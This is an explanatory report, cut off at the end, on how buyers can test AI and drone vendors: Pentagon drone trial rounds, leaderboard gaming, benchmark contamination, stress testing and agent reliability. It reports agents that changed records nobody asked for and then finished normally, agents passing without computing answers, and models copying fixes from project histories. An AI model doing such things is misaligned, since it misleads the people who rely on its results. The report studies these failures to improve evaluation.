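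Officials usually give the first order as 30,000 drones. The programme's order tracker showed 22,320, which fits the individual contracts better. Eleven vendors could have received at most 27,500 between them if no vendor's order exceeded Skycutter's 2,500.

The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as "pending inspection", so these drones had been delivered but not yet accepted. The inspectors may have found faults or may have been slow. Until they finish, a buyer should count these drones only as shipped.

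The first score included production capacity, but it poorly predicted which vendors would deliver. Evaluators had judged Ascent the most ready for production, but it was not among the three that finished. For the second round, the Pentagon required each finalist to deliver 120 drones before the trials, which tests a factory more directly than assessing its plans does.

Neros delivered early, and the Pentagon rewarded it with an order for another 2,000 drones. But delivery doesn't seem to have counted for much in the second round's rankings. Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones finished their orders and then failed to place. The tracker showed no deliveries from Perennial, which had taken over Napatree's order. According to Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, Perennial came first in deep strike, and the Pentagon ordered 8,000 more drones from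 it and 14,000 from Neros. The tracker may not reflect Perennial's record fairly, because the transfer could have confused the records and the company has supplied many other drones directly to military units.

### What repeated rounds can and can't fix

Vendors worked on resisting jamming once they knew it would count. Performance Drone Works, which missed the first leaderboard, described that round as "very basic" and said before the qualifier that it had been adapting the jam-resistant radios and navigation of a larger drone for its attack model. Neros won its places with a drone that can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. This is good evidence for short cycles, because a single competition in February would have given the Pentagon no chance to add jamming in August.

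It also supports the critics' premise that vendors work on whatever the buyer scores. Performance Drone Works learned from the first round to train soldiers quickly and to simplify the steps from launch to impact, which is what operators had rated. But vendors had other reasons to make their drones robust. Skycutter's Ukrainian partner and Neros were already supplying drones for the war in Ukraine, where Russian jamming quickly exposes weak radio links. Their success may reflect that experience more than anything the Pentagon did. Combat experience didn't guarantee a high score, though, since Ukrainian Defense Drones also has it and came sixth.

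Senator Jeanne Shaheen complained in March that six months was too slow, because Ukrainian manufacturers update their drones every two weeks. Her comparison leaves out how the Ukrainians learn what to change. Their users fly against a real enemy every day, so weaknesses show up even within two weeks. A two-week cycle of demonstrations in Georgia would not expose weaknesses in the same way unless the trials included jamming.

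The programme has since moved faster. In November it held an extra round for reusable bomber drones, and Swarm Defense built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. That left almost no time to find out how the aircraft holds up after dozens of flights, which matters much more for a reusable bomber than for a drone that flies once.

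The programme's main weakness is that the Pentagon bought more than 22,000 drones before any of its scored missions had included jamming. In its defence, the first order was worth at most $150 million, or about 14% of the budget, and had purposes besides combat. Metz wanted to give parts makers a reason to expand and units enough drones to train with, and soldiers can still learn to fly on a drone that fails under jamming. But in June he also said that the Pentagon was equipping troops with "the best drones in the world", a claim the programme had specifically declined to make on its scoring page.

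The same problem could recur on a larger scale. According to the programme's documents, the Pentagon will not test drones in extreme cold or against more sophisticated jamming until the third and fourth rounds. Those rounds begin next spring, after it has ordered about 60,000 more drones. It could order only enough for training after each round, then order the rest once the same model has passed the harder tests. But smaller orders would give suppliers less reason to build factories, which would slow the industrial expansion that the programme is also meant to encourage.

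## Keeping a benchmark informative when vendors can try many times

Some companies entered several designs in the June qualifier for the drone trials, giving them more than one chance at a place. Software vendors can have far more chances, because testing another version on a benchmark may take only minutes. This lets a score rise in three ways without the system getting better. The vendor can try many versions and report only the best result. It can tune the system to the test by keeping changes that happen to suit those items. It can also train the system on the test's contents, which researchers call contamination.

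For example, a company whose software finds trucks in photographs might run 27 versions on the buyer's 100 test photographs and submit the one that happened to score highest. It might also adjust the software's sensitivity to suit those photographs, or add them and their answers to the training data.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose the software finds the truck in 70% of all the photographs the buyer could have used. Its score on a random 100 of them will typically differ from 70% by about one standard error, which is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the vendor tries 27 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best one will on average score two standard errors above 70%, so the vendor can report about 79%.

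The table gives the average overstatement, in points, when every version has a true score of 70%.

| Versions tried | 100 items | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

Versions tested on the same photographs usually make correlated errors, because similar programs tend to miss the same trucks. If the correlation between the versions' scores is 0.8, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, and the best of 27 versions scores only about 4 points too high.

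The buyer creates the same bias by choosing the vendor with the highest score. If ten vendors each submit one version with a true score of 70%, the winning score will average 77%. If each of them first picks the best of 27 independent versions, the winner is the best of 270, and its score will average 83%. Real differences between vendors reduce the bias but don't remove it. If the vendors' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the winning score will average about 10 points above the vendors' average, and half of that lead will be luck.

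The highest scorer is still the buyer's best guess at the best vendor. But its winning score tends to overstate how well its system works, so it will probably score lower next time even if nothing has changed. This may account for part of Skycutter's fall from first place to fourth in the drone trials. A buyer can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner once more on new items.

### Tuning a system to its scores

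A vendor can tune to a test without seeing any of it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could climb a leaderboard by submitting random guesses. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a vendor submits 101 sets of random answers. It reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%, so that the sets average slightly better than chance on these questions. It then answers each question with the majority vote of the 101 sets. The combined answers will score about 79% on this test and about 50% on any other.

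Many honest engineers keep the changes that raise a benchmark score and drop the rest. Some of those changes help only on the items in the test, so these engineers overfit to it without intending to, though more slowly than someone who games it deliberately.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each language model a strength π and gives the probability that A beats B as π_A/(π_A + π_B). On the site's scale, a language model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. Companies advertise high rankings, so they have a strong incentive to improve them.

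In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several unnamed versions at once and publish only the one they preferred. To count these versions, they collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them, which is an imperfect way to identify a model. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to universities. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, in second place.

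The researchers also tried the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores for the same model benefits from this noise.

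Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, since 3,000 votes give a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would then score about 14 points too high. Eleven points is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places when four models are within 17 points of each other.

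Arena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. Some of the gain from choosing among versions is real, but separating it from luck requires votes cast after the choice, not the scores used to make it. For companies that tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

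Access to the site's data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 30%. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a start-up. Arena said that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, that larger companies built more models, and that it showed the best models more often to please visitors. These reasons could explain the inequality, but the companies that received more data still have an advantage.

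To measure that advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from the site. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the leaderboard. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The site's data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

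Arena pointed out that another language model, not people, had judged the answers, and that ArenaHard is not the leaderboard itself. The MMLU result also has limited meaning, because practice at answering visitors' questions shouldn't be expected to teach a model more facts. The training probably did make the model better at the kind of prompt that visitors write. That is useful to a buyer whose staff write similar prompts, but much less useful to one who needs a system to analyse intelligence reports.

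Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own product.

### Coding tests that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a real bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after engineers screened the problems, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

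One reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, a fix could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers might struggle to score above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for models to improve without having seen the answers.

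The other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much this raised their scores.

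OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Scores on it also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, while others reject correct ones. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, a model could score 80% only by guessing hidden requirements or knowing the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models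 were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

Two well-known benchmarks therefore lost much of their value within months of each other, although specialists had built both to fix the problems of earlier tests. A buyer who uses a public benchmark should ask engineers to inspect the items that good systems keep failing and any that systems solve suspiciously easily.

### One model with two scores

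A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but it scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted set-up uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up is for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with its developer's tools.

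| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted one. The 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the set-up, but the score is too high to be from the standard one.

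Mixing the two set-ups exaggerates progress. The same page lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. But only the July figure came from the standard set-up, on which the gain was 55 points. That is still very large, but over a third of the apparent gain came from the change of set-up. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the standard set-up understated its models' performance. The Next Web criticised the company for announcing the higher figure in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

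Both scores are correct, but the adapted score may be the better guide to what a customer will get, because customers would normally use the developer's memory features. A buyer should test each system with the software its operators will have, and use the same set-up every month.

### Evidence that reuse does little harm

For most of a decade, researchers tested their programs on the same images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If they had been tuning their programs to those images, newer programs should have done disproportionately badly on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original methods to build new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10.

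Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how Recht's team had selected the new images (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020).

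In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, but a hidden part determined the final ranking. The two scores were close in most competitions, so repeated attempts produced little overfitting (score gains on the first part that don't extend to new data).

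This complicates the case against short demonstration cycles, because performance on new items rose in step with performance on old ones despite years of competition over the same score. But the new items were very similar to the old ones, and the studies don't show how the programs would have performed in fog or against someone trying to fool them.

Large test sets are one reason for these results. ImageNet's test has 50,000 images, so the top scorer among 1,000 equally good programs with independent errors would score less than one percentage point above its true accuracy. On a 100-item test, it would score about 15 points above. Many current benchmarks have only a few hundred items, and a military buyer's test may have fewer, so they often lack this protection.

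The programs were also similar to one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet programs agreed on far more images than their accuracy alone would predict, which makes it less likely that one will outscore the others by chance. This should still hold for versions of one modern model that all answer the same questions, but it doesn't hold on Chatbot Arena, where each version gets different prompts and voters.

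The biggest change is in training data. ImageNet researchers had a convention of not training on the test images, and Kaggle kept its test answers secret. Today's language models train on much of the public internet, so a published test can end up in their training data by accident. Kaggle entrants also knew that a hidden test would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the visible score. A buyer can recreate that incentive, but a monthly demonstration on familiar items doesn't provide it.

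### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells vendors about an improvement only if it is large enough.

1. The buyer tests each submission on items that the vendor can't see.
2. The buyer compares the result with the vendor's best reported score.
3. If the new result is better by at least a fixed step, the buyer reports it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, the buyer repeats the old score.

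With a step of 5 points and a best score of 70%, a vendor that gets 72% still sees 70%, while one that gets 76% sees 75%. Random guessing no longer helps, because most submissions give the vendor no new information. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the best reported score is at most a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, even thousands of submissions add little error when the test is large.

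The Ladder works badly with small tests. Suppose a vendor submits 27 independent versions, each with a true score of 70%. On a 100-item test, the step would have to be about 13 points to keep the chance that any of them scores a full step above 70% down to 5%. On 10,000 items, about 1.3 points would do. A large step also hides real progress. If the step were 5 points, a vendor that improves by 2 points a month would see no change for two months, and a buyer who funds visible progress might drop the vendor. The Ladder also doesn't help with contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will gain enough points to clear the step.

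### Limits on submissions

Limiting the number of attempts is simpler. In the example with 100 items, cutting the number of versions from 27 to three reduces the average overstatement from 9 points to 4, and allowing only one removes it. Singh and colleagues suggested that no company test more than three versions at once. The limit should apply to the whole company, because a vendor could otherwise get around it by entering the same model under several names.

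ARC Prize bases each result on a single run and warns developers that its tests are not "an iterative development tool". It also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, although its September runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each. Running every version many times would be expensive even if it did no statistical harm.

The main drawback of limiting scored attempts is that vendors get less feedback, which is one of the best reasons for having short cycles. A buyer can avoid much of this loss by giving vendors unlimited use of a separate practice set and allowing one scored attempt each month. Bad luck also matters more when there is only one attempt, so the buyer should agree beforehand to repeat a run if the test equipment breaks, whatever the score was.

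### Fresh items every round

The most complete remedy is a new held-out test for each round, with items that vendors can't see beforehand. If a vendor picks the luckiest of its 27 versions on the old test, that version's average score on new items will fall back to 70%. Answers memorised from earlier rounds won't help either. Vendors can still tune their systems to the type of question, but this is harmless if the questions resemble the real work.

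New items cost money, and a buyer needs about 525 of them each month to bring the standard error down to 2 points at a true score of 70%, or over 3,000 for six monthly rounds. The price of each item may also rise. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model an item's usefulness as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, z is how far the item has leaked, and φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. As systems improve, only harder items can distinguish between them. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder items cost more and more because few experts can write them.

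That assumption suits tests of advanced mathematics better than most military tests. Someone buying a truck detector mainly needs test pictures of trucks in new places, weather and camouflage. Producing them requires flights and people to label the pictures, but not exceptional talent. Esposito and Zhang also argue that private test makers invest too little because others share the benefit. A buyer who relies on the results has more reason to pay, and several agencies could split the cost.

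New items also make scores harder to compare from month to month, as the remade ImageNet test showed. Running last month's version on this month's items as well solves this. Suppose the March version scored 70% in March but scores 62% on the April items, while the April version scores 68%. The vendor seems to have lost 2 points, but on the same items it has gained 6. This roughly doubles the number of runs but requires no extra items.

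Replacing items less often is cheaper but riskier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only from restricted test sets. But commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the developers receive the items during a test. The foundation therefore requires them not to keep the data, and releases a new version about once a year. Between versions, it monitors the gap between scores on public and restricted tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean that the restricted tasks have leaked. The gap becomes less useful as a warning once systems approach 100% on both.

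### Publishing every attempt

Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version permanently, including the private ones. A buyer who saw all 27 results in the earlier example would find most of them close to 70% and would be suspicious of the 79%. A buyer who knew only the number of attempts could still estimate how much the 79% was overstated.

Publishing every attempt mainly disadvantages vendors. It can discourage them from trying a new approach that does worse at first, and may show rivals which ideas are working. The buyer can reduce both problems by collecting the full record privately, publishing it only after the award, and not counting earlier attempts against anyone. But vendors can't be relied on to disclose attempts they make on their own copies of the test, so the buyer still needs to keep the scored items secret.

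## Finding failures that a demonstration does not show

New, secret test items stop vendors from tuning a system to the test, but they reveal little about conditions that none of the items contain. If a buyer replaces 500 photographs of trucks in sunshine with 500 other sunny ones, a detector that fails in fog will still score well. To find that failure, testers have to change the conditions on purpose. They can do this in six steps.

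1. List the conditions of use. Operators can describe when and where they will use the system, what equipment they will have, and what an enemy or a careless colleague might do to it.
2. Mark the conditions that the demonstration covers. A drone that flew at noon hasn't covered night, even if its brochure mentions a thermal camera.
3. Choose stress conditions for the rest, starting with those that are common in service or would do the most harm.
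4. Vary several conditions at once, because some faults appear only in combination.
5. Repeat every run, because a system that succeeds once may fail the next time in the same conditions.
6. Let adversarial testers, whose job is to make the system fail, search freely for faults that nobody put on the list.

For the third step, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of stress test. Testers can split existing results by condition, such as day and night. They can collect new data in changed conditions, for instance with a different camera. Or they can change one detail of an item, such as the colour of a truck, and check whether the system's answer changes when it shouldn't. Splitting results takes almost no extra work, so a buyer can do it after any demonstration with enough trials in each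 condition.

### Covering five conditions in six runs

Suppose a drone has to find trucks and report them to an operator. Five conditions vary, each with an easy and a hard setting, which makes 32 combinations. The vendor demonstrated the drone with all five conditions on the easy setting. Five more runs are enough to test every pair of settings.

| Run | Light | Weather | Ground | Radio | Camera angle |
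|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (demonstration) | Day | Clear | Sand | No jamming | Slanted |
| 2 | Night | Clear | Sand | Jamming | Overhead |
| 3 | Night | Fog | Sand | No jamming | Overhead |
| 4 | Night | Fog | Snow | No jamming | Slanted |
| 5 | Day | Fog | Snow | Jamming | Slanted |
| 6 | Day | Clear | Snow | Jamming | Overhead |

There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions, and each choice has four combinations, which makes 40 pairs of settings. The demonstration covers ten of them, and the six runs together cover all 40. For light and weather, for example, runs 3 and 4 have night with fog, run 2 has night with clear weather, run 5 has day with fog, and runs 1 and 6 have day with clear weather.

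A tester who started from the demonstration and changed one condition at a time would also need six runs, but those runs would cover only 30 pairs. They would miss the ten pairs in which two conditions are hard at once, such as fog at night. Covering every pair instead of every combination saves many more runs as the list gets longer. Five conditions with three settings each have 243 combinations, but 11 runs can cover every pair.

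Testing all pairs can still miss faults that need three settings at once. Suppose the drone steers by its camera when a jammer blocks its radio, and the camera can cope with darkness or fog but not both. The drone then fails only when it is jammed at night in fog, and none of the six runs combines these three conditions. The runs cover 55 of the 80 possible combinations of three settings. Ten well-chosen runs would cover all 80, but an engineer who suspects a particular combination should just add a run for it.

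Explaining a failure also takes some work. If only run 2 fails, and a pair of settings is responsible, that pair must be absent from every other run. Three pairs qualify: night with jamming, night with clear weather, and jamming over sand. The testers can repeat run 2 by day, and then at night without jamming. If the drone succeeds both times, night with jamming is the likely cause.

This assumes that the fault causes a failure every time. If it causes one only now and then, a single run will often miss it. Flying each of the six runs 20 times takes 120 flights, compared with 640 for all 32 combinations. Even after 20 flights without a failure, each set of conditions could still have a failure rate of almost 14%.

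### Two military tests in changed conditions

The US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising targets that performed much worse when a few conditions changed. The program did well on data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanted angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021).

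The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy rate that officials believed it had. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions. The 25% score he described came from a test, although Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is worrying because an operator might use the confidence figure to decide which targets to check.

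Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the published result doesn't show which of them caused the failure. With a few more runs that changed them separately, the engineers would have learned what kind of data to collect.

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that tries out commercial technology, tested attack drones from two companies under jamming in Alaska. The companies knew about the jamming, since the project was looking for drones that could strike targets despite it. AV's Red Dragon doesn't need satellites to navigate, but Defense News' *Jammed and Confused* reports that it repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire.

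Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to explain the failures because software bugs could have interacted with the jamming. The trial was also small, and two other companies on the project did not take part. The vendors made progress within the four days, and by the end both drones were getting closer to their targets. A short trial can expose a weakness early if it includes a difficult condition, and this one did so before any military service had agreed to buy the drones. The result is also a reason not to count jamming as covered until someone has tested the system under it.

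### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can pass a test by using a shortcut. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which examines medical questions with images, defines a shortcut as a signal that is irrelevant to the skill being tested but still lets a model beat chance. The truck detector, for example, had learned to look for tyre tracks.

Testers can look for shortcuts by removing information the system is supposed to need. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave AI models medical questions from the journal JAMA with and without their images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% and 74.9%. The two models were less than two points apart with the images but eight points apart without them.

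A high score without the images doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut, since the description of the patient may contain enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore chose 175 questions from another journal that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without images fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been relying on familiar combinations of questions and options. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

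The researchers also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Newer models did modestly better than older ones under the stress tests, so part of the progress on the ordinary benchmarks was real.

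A buyer can do the same with the truck detector by painting only the trucks out of some photographs and only the tracks out of others. If the detector still reports trucks in the first set or stops reporting them in the second, it is relying on the tracks.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models that a vendor trained in the same way on the same data can behave differently in new conditions because training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ elsewhere. Several solutions fit the data, and which one the model learns depends on chance.

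To measure this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They tested them all on ordinary ImageNet images, on distorted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
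| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The 50 classifiers' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best classifier would get about 25% of the pixelated images right and the worst about 14%, while all 50 would be within about half a percentage point of each other on the ordinary test. A classifier's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on distorted ones, so a buyer who picked the top scorer on the ordinary test would have been choosing almost at random for performance on pixelated images.

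The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger model. It was much more robust on average, scoring 55.5% on pixelated images, but its copies still varied more on most of the distorted images than on ordinary ones. The researchers also tested ten copies of a program that detects eye disease, and the copies' results again differed more on unfamiliar images, in this case photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

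Later work has found that the size of the effect depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) adapted language models to various tasks using five seeds. The variances it reports imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on the most sensitive task, but only 0.3 on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to comparisons of medical-imaging models and finds that more evidence is then needed to call one model better than another.

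This matters for monthly releases because retraining can change a model's weaknesses by chance. The May version may match the April version's demonstration score and still do worse in fog, even if nobody made a mistake. Testers therefore need to repeat the stress tests whenever the vendor retrains the model.

If retraining takes little compute, the buyer can also ask for several copies of the model trained with different random seeds. If they all fail in fog, the training data probably need more fog. If some do well, the vendor can keep the best one, provided the buyer retests it on new images to rule out luck.

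### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An AI agent may succeed at a task once and fail at the same task later. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each model 20 times on each task, with another AI model playing the customer, and then checked whether the agent had left the database in the right state.

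| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, so they would look equally good in a demonstration with one attempt per task, but they would be very different to work with. A manager could give Claude Opus 5 the kinds of task it always passed and assign the kinds it never passed to people. GPT-5.4 passed more of the tasks at least once, but on about two thirds of them nobody could predict whether it would succeed.

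An audience would also miss many of the failures. In about 81% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, the agent changed at least one record and then finished normally. In 43%, it made changes nobody had asked for. Testers should therefore check the records instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, found similar problems on 108 professional tasks. Over five runs, between 18% and 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, moved between pass, partial credit and fail. Some agents passed without any sign that they had computed the answer. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all of the paper's checks, but the checks reject any pass that they can't verify. The researchers work for Centific, an AI vendor.

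In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to see whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has a consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04. With five runs per task, luck would raise the second agent's measured consistency to about 0.23.

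Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on 26 customer-service tasks and hardly any on 165 research tasks. Consistency stayed low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. The newest models handled rewording only modestly better. Recent models did break noticeably fewer rules, and their stated confidence was noticeably closer to their actual success rate.

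These results cover two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and the overall reliability score depends on how the researchers weighted its parts. The newer models that Li and colleagues tested give more reason for optimism about consistency, since the number of tasks with mixed results fell from 358 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 129 for GPT-6 Astra. But average success also fell, so a buyer who tracked only one of these figures would have misjudged the new release.

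*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also recommends recording how severe each error is and how long the agent takes to return to a safe state. An agent that fails often but stops and asks for help can be safer than one that rarely fails but deletes files when it does.

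### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Vendors naturally fill a demonstration with questions that their system can answer. Users will also ask questions that it can't, and a confident wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but doesn't penalise refusals. The firm also reports, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

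This guessing rate can change a lot from one release to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would get about 37 of the others wrong at the higher rate and about 20 at the lower one. But the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a buyer also needs to know its accuracy. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses at a rate of 51% makes about five errors, while one that answers 30 correctly and guesses at a rate of 10% makes seven.

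The test can also change. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models were no worse. A buyer should therefore compare releases only on the same version of the test.

A buyer can run a small version of this test on its own material. For an assistant that answers questions about maintenance manuals, testers could include 50 questions that the manuals don't answer and count how often the assistant invents a torque setting.

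### Searching without a list

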